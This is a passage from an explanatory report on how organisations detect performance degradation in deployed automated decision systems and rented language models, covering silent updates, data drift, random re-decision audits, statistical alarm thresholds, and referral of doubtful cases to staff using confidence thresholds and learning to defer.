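Organisations that use a language model usually rent it from a supplier and access it by name over the internet. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects what users see but is not publicly disclosed. The supplier may change the model itself, its hidden instructions, its safety filters, or the rules that determine which model answers a request.

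A supplier can change the model behind a name without changing the name. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model since May 2024. Anthropic and Google tell customers that some of their model names point to newer models over time. All nine suppliers that Abraham and Bucknall examined also offer dated or numbered versions, which an agency can choose instead. None of the nine published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one described in its safety documents.

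In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for unannounced changes by sending the same one-letter request every hour to 189 model services for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes on 29 services, or slightly less than one per service per year. None of the 19 services run by OpenAI changed, while 34 of the 37 changes affected models whose files anyone can download, hosted by various companies. The method can detect tiny alterations, but it does not show whether the answers became better or worse.

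Some changes to a model after launch clearly matter. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name had not changed, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) lists problems customers may experience after an update, including less accurate answers, refusals of requests the model used to accept, and output in a format their own software cannot read. Format errors are the easiest to notice because they may stop the customer's program from working, which a slightly less accurate summary of a medical report would not do.

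A system's average accuracy can also stay the same while the cases it gets wrong change. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) gave AI tools 12 mathematics tasks to classify and repeated the test later. One tool, Coteach, fell from 75% correct to 50%. Google's Gemini got 7 of the 12 right both times, but not the same 7. Twelve tasks are too few to prove much, especially as language models sometimes change their answers without any update. In an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, one model gave a different answer 2.8% of the time when the same version was asked again, and the other did so 7% of the time. Still, if a benefits agency's errors move to different claimants while its error rate stays the same, some people will start receiving wrong decisions without any change in the monthly figures.

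### How common and how fast

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) measured this decline in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, the usual starting point for such measurements. They paired four standard types of model with 32 datasets from hospitals, airlines, weather records and the stock market. In 20,000 simulated launches, they trained a model on one year of data and tested it at a random later date without retraining. Quality declined in 91% of the 128 pairs, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt changes.

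That percentage covers only predictions of quantities, such as flight delays and waiting times, and it shows how many combinations got worse but not by how much. The patterns of decline are more useful. Some models declined slowly, while others stayed accurate for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network failed this way while a simple linear model remained accurate. In other cases, the typical error hardly changed but the worst errors grew.

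Retraining helps, though it may not be enough. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud-detection models on four successive periods. Their F1 score, which combines the share of frauds caught with the share of flags that are right, fell by 24% to 30%. The steepest fall came as the fraud rate dropped from 3.49% to 3.13%. That drop alone would lower the score by about a tenth at most, so something else had probably changed too. Retrained models scored 6% to 10% higher than the original models, but then also declined.

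The veterans' score is better evidence about a system in real use, and its performance fell suddenly. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change in performance between the 2016 and 2018 scores, then a clear fall over the next two years. An annual check ending in 2018 would have given no warning. Gradual decline is also hard to detect, because no single month looks unusual. *dashi* (2026), which describes software for studying such shifts, warns that a slow decline may go unnoticed until someone revises the model.

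### What a reviewer could notice

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one patient's report, from systemic oversight, in which developers look at results across many cases. Most of the causes above are hard to see from a single file:

| Cause | Usual onset | Could a reviewer notice it in one case? |
|---|---|---|
| Data drift | Gradual, or sudden in a crisis | Sometimes, if the case is of an unfamiliar kind |
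| Changed base rate | Either | No, because each flag looks the same as before |
| Concept drift, including people adapting | Usually gradual | Rarely, because the outcome comes later |
| Broken data feed | Sudden | Yes, with access to the original document |
| Law changed, code unchanged | Sudden | Yes, if the reviewer knows the new law |
| Training on past decisions | Grows with each retraining | No, because the missing cases are not in the file |
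| Silent update | Sudden | Sometimes, if a fact is missing or the model refuses |

Even a reviewer who spots an error can seldom tell whether it is new. If a summary omits a sentence from a doctor's letter, the model may have changed last week or may always have done this. Colleagues who compare notes may also be wrong to think a tool is getting worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes by people who compared answers from two unnamed language models. People judged the models more harshly over time, even though the versions were fixed. In the 14 model pairs that appeared often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became stricter, probably because they had grown used to better models.

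Complaints about a system can still point to a real fault. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults that intermittently worsened its Claude models in August and early September 2025. Users began to report poor answers in early August, but the company could not easily distinguish these reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

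## Monitoring a system for degradation

Monitoring means measuring an automated system at regular intervals, comparing the results with those at launch, and acting when they get worse. Without it, organisations tend to discover faults by luck. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. One had worked at a medical institution whose laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. Staff found out only because a researcher thought the data made no sense.

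A full routine has seven steps:

1. At launch, staff record a baseline: the software version, the mix of cases, the share of cases it approves, refuses and refers, and its error rate.
2. Every day or week, a program compares the incoming cases with the baseline.
3. The program makes the same comparison for the system's outputs.
4. Every month, staff decide a random sample of cases again.
5. The organisation sets alarm thresholds in advance for each of these measurements.
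6. A named person must respond to an alarm by a deadline.
7. That person corrects the fault, retrains the model, narrows the system's scope or switches it off.

Stanford Health Care, a hospital system in California, uses plans of this kind. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) recommends that each plan state what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do. The plans also cover whether a system still benefits patients and clinicians, since a tool can work as designed but no longer be worth keeping.

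The baseline error rate takes more work to measure than the other baseline figures. If staff re-decide 400 cases at launch and find 8 errors, the estimate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.9% and 3.9%. With 40 errors in 2,000 cases, the range narrows to about 1.4% to 2.7%. A baseline also applies only to one version of the system. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends locking each released version and reassessing performance whenever someone retrains the model or changes a threshold or the way data enters it.

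### Checking inputs and outputs

Input checks look for data drift. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each category at launch with the share now:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of category i at launch, aᵢ is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. A category that has not changed adds nothing, and one that has grown or shrunk adds a positive amount. For a quantity such as income, analysts first divide the values into bands. In this invented example, a benefits agency tracks its applicants' main source of income:

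| Main source of income | At launch | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Self-employment | 20% | 25% | 25% |
| None | 10% | 15% | 25% |
| PSI | 0 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that financial firms typically treat a PSI above 0.2 as a significant shift, although this threshold has no theoretical basis or known error rate. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives 0.25 as an example threshold for medical systems. The agency's PSI after 12 months would exceed the first threshold but not the second.

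Checking many inputs produces false alarms. If each of 22 independent checks has a 1% chance of a false alarm in a month, at least one will go off in about 20% of normal months. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 inputs with a measure similar to PSI. Chance variation set off occasional alerts before anything had changed, and the alerts did not correspond to the size of the real drift. A real shift may also be harmless. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with loss of performance.

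Output checks track the system's decisions, such as the share of cases it refuses, the share it refers and the average award. A sudden jump in refusals can reveal a broken data feed within a day. The checks have to allow for normal variation, though. One hospital specialist interviewed by Owens and colleagues said that predictions always drift, partly because people get more done on Mondays than on Fridays. Comparing a Monday with earlier Mondays avoids false alarms caused by this weekly pattern.

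An agency that rents a language model can send it the same test cases every week to catch unannounced updates. Staff should run each case several times at launch to learn how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed.

None of these checks can find concept drift if the mix of cases stays the same. The system computes its outputs from the inputs, so if the inputs look the same, the outputs do too, even when the right answers have changed. Solozobov tested this by adding artificial drift to data on about 590,000 card transactions. A combination of input and output checks caught every shift that changed the inputs, but missed the one that changed only which transactions were fraudulent. Fraudsters have a reason to produce this kind of drift, because a fraud that resembles an ordinary purchase is harder to stop.

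### Why accuracy is hard to observe

The direct way to find degradation is to compare the system's decisions with the right answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of research and industry practice, describes this comparison as the main method of monitoring performance. It works only when the right answers are available.

The outcomes needed to check a system's decisions often arrive late. A bank learns of card fraud days or weeks afterwards, when the customer reports it. The outcome of an insurance claim can take months or years. Solozobov calls the wait a blind period. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* tested an alarm based on a model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are right. When outcomes were known at once, the alarm went off shortly after the model's performance began to decline. With delays of months or years, which are realistic in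 mental health care, it had not gone off by the end of the simulation.

Some monitoring software fills this gap by estimating accuracy from the model's own confidence scores. If a system approves 850 claims and gives each a 2% chance of being ineligible, the software estimates 17 errors. If the true share of ineligible claimants in that group doubles to 4% but the scores stay the same, the software still estimates 17 errors when there are 34. Solozobov points out that this method usually overestimates performance under concept drift, when an accurate estimate matters most.

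In other cases, the decision itself prevents anyone from learning the right answer, which researchers call the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* illustrates it with bail, since a court can see whether a defendant fails to return only if the judge released that person. Lenders likewise have no repayment records for the applicants they refused. According to research described in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), testing a lending model only on approved applicants therefore gives a systematically false picture of its accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

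A benefits agency that checks only the claims it approves can miss most of its errors. Suppose a system approves 900 claims and refuses 100. Later checks on the people receiving money find that 18 were ineligible, so the agency reports an error rate of 2%. If 30 of the refusals were also wrong, the true rate is 48 in 1,000, or 4.8%, and the agency has no record of those 30 mistakes. A few refused claimants may appeal, but many will assume that the agency was right.

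### Deciding a random sample again

An agency can fill much of this gap by auditing a sample of decisions, including refusals, that a program picks at random. Experienced staff decide those cases again from the evidence, and the share they decide differently is an estimate of the system's error rate. The sample has to be random because staff would otherwise pick cases that looked odd, and the result would describe only those cases.

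Unemployment insurance in the United States is a large working example of this kind of monitoring. The U.S. Department of Labor's *UIPL 11-24* describes how state agencies draw random samples of both paid and denied claims every week. Investigators who are independent of the original decision then check whether each payment or denial was proper. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' advocacy group NELP, explains that states must take part and that the programme aims to find system-wide problems and prevent future errors. The programme was still running in December 2025, when the department's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gave states their deadlines for completing that year's cases. German tax law also requires staff to check automated tax assessments at random.

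Re-deciding cases works well for these benefits because an investigator can usually find out what the claimant earned or why a job ended. It works less well for loans. An auditor can check that the lender used correct data and followed its own policy, but can't tell whether a refused applicant would have repaid. To find out, the lender would have to approve a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse, and accept some losses.

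Auditors should judge each case by the current law and the original documents. Judging it by the software's own rules would repeat the mistake Australian agencies made with job-seeker penalties. When a case requires judgement, two auditors can decide it separately and a third can settle any disagreement. This keeps one auditor's strictness from being mistaken for a fault in the system.

If each case takes half an hour, auditing 400 decisions a month takes 200 staff hours, which is more than one full-time job. Large agencies can audit a smaller share of their decisions, because the precision of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of cases audited. A sample of 400 gives nearly as precise an estimate for two million decisions as for 20,000.

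### Setting the alarm

Suppose an agency makes 20,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 2%, and audits 400 of them. It expects 8 errors in the sample, but chance will produce more in some months and fewer in others. The probability of exactly k errors among n audited decisions, when the error rate is p, is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Adding these probabilities for every k from the alarm threshold upwards gives the chance of an alarm. The table shows three possible thresholds.

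| Alarm at | False alarm, error rate still 2% | Alarm if the rate rises to 3% | Alarm if the rate rises to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 errors | 6% of months | 42% | 96% |
| 15 errors | 1.6% | 23% | 90% |
| 17 errors | 0.3% | 10% | 79% |

With the threshold at 15, the agency has a false alarm about once in five years and a 90% chance of catching a rise to 5% in the first full month. This is a sensible choice if an alarm leads to an expensive investigation. If it only leads to an audit of another 400 cases, a threshold of 13 may be better.

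The later an agency detects a rise in errors, the more wrong decisions it issues. At 20,000 decisions a month, an increase in the error rate from 2% to 5% means 600 more wrong decisions every month. If the alarm comes at the end of the month, the agency has already issued those decisions and also has to find and reopen the cases.

A monthly threshold is weak against a small rise, as the 23% in the table shows. Statisticians deal with this by adding up the evidence over several months. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how far each month's errors exceed a reference value, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

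Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 10)

Here xₜ is the number of errors in month t and Sₜ is the running total. The reference value of 10 lies between the 8 errors expected at a rate of 2% and the 12 expected at 3%. The total therefore tends to return to zero when the system is normal and to grow when it is not. In this invented run, the agency sounds an alarm when the total reaches 7:

| Month | Errors found | Difference from 10 | Running total |
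|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 11 | +1 | 3 |
| 4 | 13 | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | +2 | 8 (alarm) |

No single month came near 15 errors. With these settings, the chart takes about 4 months on average to detect a rise to 3%, against 4.4 for the monthly threshold, and gives a false alarm once in nearly eight years instead of once in five years. The improvement is modest, and the monthly threshold is more likely to detect a larger rise, to 5%, in the first month. An agency can easily use both, but it will then get false alarms from each.

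Checking the results more often raises the chance of a false alarm. An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Solozobov recommends considering tests designed to remain valid no matter how often someone checks the results.

A simple test of this kind starts with a score of 1. For each audited decision that turns out wrong, the analyst multiplies the score by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, because an error is 2.5 times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 2%. For each correct decision, the analyst multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the error rate is 2%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the rate is 5% from the start, the score reaches 20 after roughly 200 audited decisions, about two weeks' work at this agency. During a long period with few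 errors, however, the score falls close to zero, and it would then take a long time to reach 20 if the error rate rose. The analyst therefore has to restart the test periodically, and every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm.

These calculations assume that acting on a prediction doesn't change the outcome being counted. That is reasonable when auditors re-decide benefit claims, but not when nurses call high-risk patients and keep some of them out of hospital. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that such interventions can cause extra false alarms or long delays in detection.

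One remedy in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) is to study, before monitoring starts, which patients receive the intervention, and then to weight those who do not receive it accordingly. If nurses call four in five patients of a certain kind, each one they do not call counts as five. The method fails when nurses call almost everyone, because a few patients then have to represent all the rest.

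### Errors in small groups

A group that makes up 5% of cases accounts for only about 20 of the 400 decisions audited each month. At an error rate of 2%, auditors will find no errors in the group in 67% of months. If the rate rises to 5%, they will still find none in 36% of months. Even a rate of 20% would add fewer than 4 errors to the 8 the agency normally expects across all cases, so the overall alarm probably wouldn't go off.

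The agency can wait and combine a year of results, or it can sample the group more heavily. Suppose it audits 200 decisions from the group and 200 from everyone else, and finds 10 errors in the group (5%) and 4 among the others (2%). Simply adding these up gives 14 errors in 400, or 3.5%, which is too high because the group is overrepresented. The agency has to weight each rate by the group's share of all cases:

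0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.15%

Sampling one group more heavily leaves fewer audits for everybody else, so the overall estimate becomes less precise. Its standard error, a measure of typical sampling error, rises from 0.7 to about 0.9 percentage points. This loss of precision is reasonable if the agency has reason to worry about the group.

The American unemployment audits also examine about the same number of cases for each type of denial. A specimen report, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement BAM Denied Claims Accuracy Sample Error Rates Report*, contains 127 to 131 completed audits for each of three types, although the most common type has more than twice as many denials as the least common. Investigators can therefore study denials based on past earnings about as closely as denials based on the reason a job ended.

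An agency has to decide in advance which groups to examine. These can be legally protected groups or practical categories, such as people with several employers or people who applied on paper. Setting a separate alarm for each of 20 groups makes false alarms more likely, so the agency should either raise the thresholds or treat a group alarm as a reason to audit more cases from that group.

### Hiding the system's answer

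Auditors should decide each case before they see what the system decided. Otherwise automation bias will make the system look better than it is.

*The LLM Effect* (2024) measured how a language model's suggestions affected experts who labelled transcripts. The experts' agreement with the model, corrected for chance, averaged 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found a similar effect in an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. Suggestions from a model made people more confident but not faster. When the researchers tested the model against the resulting labels, its F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, was up to 0.56 higher on some labels than when they used labels from people who had worked unaided.

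Both experiments involved interpretation, so the effect may be smaller where the answer is a figure on a payslip. But even a moderate effect can keep an alarm from going off. Suppose the error rate has risen to 5% and auditors who see the system's answers overlook 40% of the errors they would otherwise have found. They will record 12 errors on average instead of 20, and the chance of reaching the threshold of 15 will drop from 90% to 23%.

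Before an auditor opens a case file, someone has to remove anything that reveals the answer, such as the refusal letter or a note that the system flagged the claim. Auditors can also guess the answer if they know that the sample contains only refusals, so it is better to include approvals too.

### Overrides, complaints and reversals

Audits are slow and expensive, so organisations also watch figures they already collect. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* lists frequent overrides among the practical warning signs. The override rate takes almost no work to measure and is available the same day.

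A low override rate can mean that the system is right or that nobody is checking. If a system has an error rate of 2% and reviewers catch half the errors, they override 1% of all decisions. If the error rate rises to 5% while overworked reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, they still override 1%. A rising rate is also ambiguous, since new staff or a new instruction from management can raise it while the system stays the same.

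Overrides also reveal little about cases the system should have flagged but did not, because staff have no alert to dismiss. Hundreds of American hospitals began using the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false.

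Complaints can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to measure. The sudden rise in calls to HMRC about suspended Child Benefit reflected a real problem. But people complain only if they know about a decision, suspect that it is wrong and have time to pursue it. People who are overpaid seldom complain. A news report can also double the number of complaints about a system that has not changed. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) concludes from experience with a hospital's AI agent that quality monitoring cannot rely on user complaints or after-the-fact audits alone.

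The reversal rate is the share of reviewed or appealed decisions that someone changes. Its advantage is that a person has looked at the evidence, but frequent reversals can be hard to interpret. *The human-review queue is the next digital divide*, an opinion piece by do Nascimento, lists several possible causes: badly chosen confidence thresholds, poor data, a confusing form, or a model that does not fit the service. The rate also covers only decisions that reached a reviewer, and people who appeal are not typical of everyone who received a wrong decision. In Michigan, for example, a rate based on appeals would have left out all the fraud penalties that were not appealed.

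An agency can best use these figures to decide when to run an extra audit. If overrides of one type of claim double in a week, it can sample 200 of those claims the next day to find out why. It should not report any of the three figures as the system's error rate, or treat a month without unusual figures as evidence that the system is working.

### Responding to an alarm

*Learning Health Systems for Chronic Disease* advises organisations to define in advance at least two or three conditions that automatically trigger a review, and to make a standing group responsible for responding. A group can share the work, but one named person should have the duty to act and the authority to stop the system. Otherwise, each department may assume that another is dealing with the problem, and a known fault can continue for months, as it did with Australia's unlawful payment cancellations.

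The person responsible should first have somebody read the files in which the auditors found errors. Fifteen are often enough to show a pattern, such as payroll data from the same supplier or claims made under a recently amended rule. If the errors have nothing in common, a second sample will help show whether the alarm was false.

A broken data feed or an outdated rule should be corrected directly, and retraining would make matters worse if it taught the model to accept bad data. Retraining suits concept drift if the new training cases include refused cases with reliable answers. The audited cases can help provide these, though there may be too few to train a model on their own. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of research on deployed medical systems, mentions a study in which monitoring that accounted for the system's effect on outcomes avoided harmful retraining.

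The agency can also narrow the system's scope while it looks for a remedy. If most errors concern self-employed claimants, it can send those claims to staff and continue to automate the rest. The same review describes hospitals changing the rules that route cases to a model, adding a second human reading, or replacing the model. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends choosing between such measures according to the level of risk, and withdrawing the system only as a last resort.

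Switching a system off is difficult when people depend on it for payments. An agency should therefore set a shutdown threshold before launch, when nobody is under pressure to keep the system running. In the example above, the threshold might be 25 errors in a month, which a system with a 2% error rate would almost never produce by chance. The agency also needs to keep enough trained staff to handle the most urgent claims by hand, or it will not be able to act when the threshold is reached.

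### How much monitoring organisations do

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* reports that 11 of 36 countries audit government AI after deployment, while 14 require a risk assessment before launch and 12 have internal committees to review the use of AI. The OECD suggests that checks before launch may be more common because they fit into existing procedures for approving and buying systems. Auditing a running system requires new staff and a permanent budget.

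These figures cover 2023 and 2024, and many governments said they were developing further controls. Australia, for example, has since told agencies that it expects ongoing monitoring. However, a country can count among the 11 without auditing all of its systems, and the survey does not show whether the audits include a random sample of decisions. The OECD warns of "audit washing", in which poorly designed audits create false confidence.

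American hospitals report much more monitoring. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2024 evaluated or monitored at least some of their models after launch, and 58% did so for all or most of them. Another 18% answered "don't know", although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about half of the hospitals approached took part.

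The survey did not establish what the hospitals meant by monitoring. The interviews by Owens and colleagues suggest that hospitals may often do very little. One senior hospital official said his institution had monitored nothing about five years earlier and had then begun checking once a year. The researchers found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any institution their interviewees described. They attribute this partly to incentives, because a hospital may escape liability for harm it never knew about. Their 21 interviewees are not a representative sample, and Stanford's programme shows that some hospitals do more.

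Only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration came with a manufacturer's plan for surveillance after deployment, according to a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025). Organisations may also measure what is easy to measure. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* describes a monitoring plan for AI note-taking software that covered 8,527 patient visits. The plan tracked the time doctors spent on notes and their burnout, but not whether the notes were accurate.

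*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The 2024 survey asked about monitoring only for predictive AI, so its 79% monitoring figure does not cover generative tools. These are also harder to monitor, because an auditor has to compare a summary with the whole record to find a missing sentence. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring deployed AI and reported repeated calls for further guidance.

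## Sending unusual cases to a person

By the time monitoring shows that a system has got worse, it has already decided the affected cases. Referral protects people earlier, because the system passes a doubtful case to a person instead of deciding it. Software will produce an answer for almost any input, however odd, so developers have to give it a way to recognise the cases it should refer.

### Triggers, unfamiliar cases and requests

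The simplest way to send unusual cases to a person is a fixed trigger, a written rule that refers a case to staff when it meets a condition, such as an award above a set amount or two records that disagree. Staff can read such a rule, test it and explain it to an applicant, but somebody has to think of the condition first. Australia's tool for assessing aged care repeatedly failed to recognise how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. The government announced a priority route for them in June 2026, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. A rule like this doesn't help someone whose illness progresses as fast but isn't listed.

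Software can also measure how far a new case lies from the cases it learned from. Suppose a model learned from housing claims in which rent tends to rise with income, with a correlation of 0.8. A new claimant's income is 1.5 standard deviations below the average and her rent is 1.5 above it. Neither figure is remarkable, but the combination is. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, takes the correlation into account. For two quantities it is

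D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

where a and b are the number of standard deviations from each average and r is the correlation. This claimant gets a D² of 22.5. A claimant whose income and rent are both 1.5 standard deviations below average gets only 2.5. If the data follow a bell curve, about 1% of ordinary cases exceed 9.2, so the agency could refer everything above that. At 1,000 claims a day, it would be sending staff about 10 perfectly ordinary claims as well.

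The system may still decide an unfamiliar case correctly. This method also uses only recorded facts, so it can miss a claimant who has just fled a violent partner but whose form looks ordinary in every field.

The applicant, though, knows about the partner. Some systems therefore let applicants ask for a person to handle their case, and German tax law provides for a field on the form where they can do so. These requests can reveal facts that no detector could find, but only if applicants realise that their circumstances are unusual and that software is about to make the decision.

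### Chow's rule

Statistical systems most often decide a case only if the probability of their most likely answer is above a set level, called a confidence threshold. C. K. Chow, an engineer working on machines that read printed characters, showed in 1957 and 1970 where to set this threshold.

Let p be the probability that the most likely answer is right. If the software decides, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a wrong decision. If it refers the case, the cost is that of the review, which Chow's rule expresses as a fraction d of the cost of a wrong decision. Deciding is at least as cheap as referring when

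1 − p ≤ d, or p ≥ 1 − d

If a review costs £15 and a wrong decision costs £300, the ratio d is 0.05, and the software should decide only cases where p, its probability of being right, is at least 95%. When p is 97%, letting the software decide has an expected cost of £9, which is less than the cost of a review. When p is 90%, the expected cost is £30, so the case should go to a person.

The rule assumes that reviewers are always right. If they get 4% of the referred cases wrong, each referral costs another £12 on average and the threshold falls to 91%. So if reviewers are weak, there is reason to automate more cases or to improve the reviewing.

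It also treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claim costs £900, because the family falls behind with its rent, and wrongly paying one costs £150. The software should then approve a claim when the claimant is at least 90% likely to be eligible, but refuse only when the claimant is at least 98.3% likely to be ineligible. Many models will never predict ineligibility that reliably. The Finnish Centre for Pensions follows a similar logic in automating grants but not refusals.

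Deciding what an error costs, and whose costs to count, is harder than the arithmetic. An agency that counts only the £60 it spends on correcting a mistake will set the threshold at 75%. That calculation leaves out the claimant's missed rent, and the formula has no check for such omissions.

### Confident errors

Chow's rule needs the true probability that a decision is right, but the software supplies only a score. Staff can test the scores by taking 1,000 past decisions with scores around 95% and counting how many were right. If only 880 were right instead of 950, each of those decisions has an expected cost of £36, more than twice the price of a review. The software has been making these decisions without referring any to a person.

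Recalculating the scores can correct an average like that, but it cannot identify an individual wrong decision with a high confidence score, because nothing distinguishes it from the correct ones. Confidence thresholds are weakest in these cases. A model that receives a false income figure from an employer may produce a very high score, which is reasonable given its input. Fixed rules have no score at all. Robodebt's averaging produced a debt for a student with seasonal work as readily as for anyone else, and no threshold would have stopped it. Only an audit sample that includes high-confidence decisions will find errors of this kind.

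Confident errors may also fall more heavily on some groups than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) used five image and text datasets to test models that answer only the cases they are confident about, an approach called selective prediction or selective classification. As the models declined more cases, average accuracy on the rest rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and accuracy fell for some groups.

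An invented example shows how a gap can widen while both groups seem to benefit:

| | Majority group | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 900 | 100 |
| Wrong if the software decides everything | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Cases referred | 150 (17%) | 40 (40%) |
| Cases still automated | 750 | 60 |
| Wrong among those | 30 (4%) | 16 (27%) |

The gap grows from 20 percentage points to almost 23. Among cases that stay automated, a minority applicant goes from being three times as likely as a majority applicant to receive a wrong decision to almost seven times as likely. The cause is usually that the model relies on a shortcut that works for most people. One of the datasets contained photographs of water birds and land birds, mostly against matching backgrounds. A model that has learned to use the background will confidently misclassify a water bird standing on land. If a model gets most of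 a group wrong in this way, raising the confidence threshold tends to leave its most confident errors automated.

Jones and colleagues also tested models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, and found that declining the doubtful cases then helped each group. So a threshold does not fix a model that works badly for some people. None of the five datasets concerned benefits or taxes, so the size of the effect there is uncertain. An agency can check by calculating the error rate among automated decisions separately for each group.

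### Learning to defer

Using a confidence threshold to select cases for review doesn't take into account whether reviewers would be more accurate than the model. Suppose a model decides 85% of students' claims and 93% of self-employed people's claims correctly, while reviewers decide 84% and 99% correctly. There are 100 claims of each kind, and reviewers have time for 100 in total. A 90% threshold sends them the students' claims, because the model's confidence is lower for those. Reviewers then make 16 errors and the model makes 7, for a total of 23. If reviewers took the self-employed people's claims instead, they would make 1 error and the model would make 15, for a total of 16.

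Models can learn this division of labour, an approach that Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) called learning to defer in *Predict Responsibly*. Training penalises the model for its own mistakes when it answers and for the reviewer's mistakes when it defers, plus any added penalty for using the reviewer's time. The model therefore learns to defer where the reviewer has an advantage, perhaps because she can read a letter that the model never receives. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) showed how to train such a model by treating "defer" as one more possible answer.

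In the experiments by Madras and colleagues, deferring made the combined system more accurate or fairer even when the reviewers were biased or inconsistent, but those reviewers were simulated. A real agency would need records of its staff's decisions on many cases where it also knows the right answer, and few agencies have them. The model also learns the strengths of the particular staff it was trained on. If the three people who understood self-employment accounts retire, the model will keep sending those accounts to their replacements.

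### Sorting documents in Gipuzkoa

The provincial council of Gipuzkoa, in Spain's Basque Country, uses confidence thresholds for the fairly harmless task of sending items to the right department. Its registry receives more than 1.6 million items a year, and staff used to classify up to 100,000 of them by hand. Kum, in *Spanish local body turns to AI*, reports that this took 8,300 hours a year, or five full-time jobs, and that about 8% of the entries involved errors and reassignments.

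Since October 2025, a system named ERREKA has sorted the entries into three bands by confidence. It sends high-confidence documents straight to a department. For medium-confidence documents, it suggests a department, which an employee approves with one click. Staff still classify low-confidence documents themselves. The developers trained the model on 38,037 documents that staff had already classified, then ran it alongside the normal process for seven months on more than 19,000 entries. It now classifies nearly 80% of entries automatically, with an overall accuracy of 93.4%.

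An overall figure like this is little help in judging whether the thresholds are in the right place, because that depends on the accuracy within each band. If the high band is 99% right and the low band 70%, the design is working. If they are 94% and 92%, the scores hardly distinguish easy documents from hard ones, and the council would do about as well sorting them at random.

The council's own hours come to about five minutes per document. If a misrouted document takes up another 15 minutes in the wrong department, then d in Chow's rule is one third, and ERREKA could reasonably route any document for which its confidence is at least 67%. The same mistake could be far more serious for an appeal with a legal deadline, so it makes sense to give such documents a higher threshold or always send them to a person.

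The middle band saves the most staff time per human decision, but it is also where a person is most likely to approve without reading. Some of those approvals are probably of very little use as a check. That is tolerable here because a department that receives the wrong letter can pass it on.

### German tax returns

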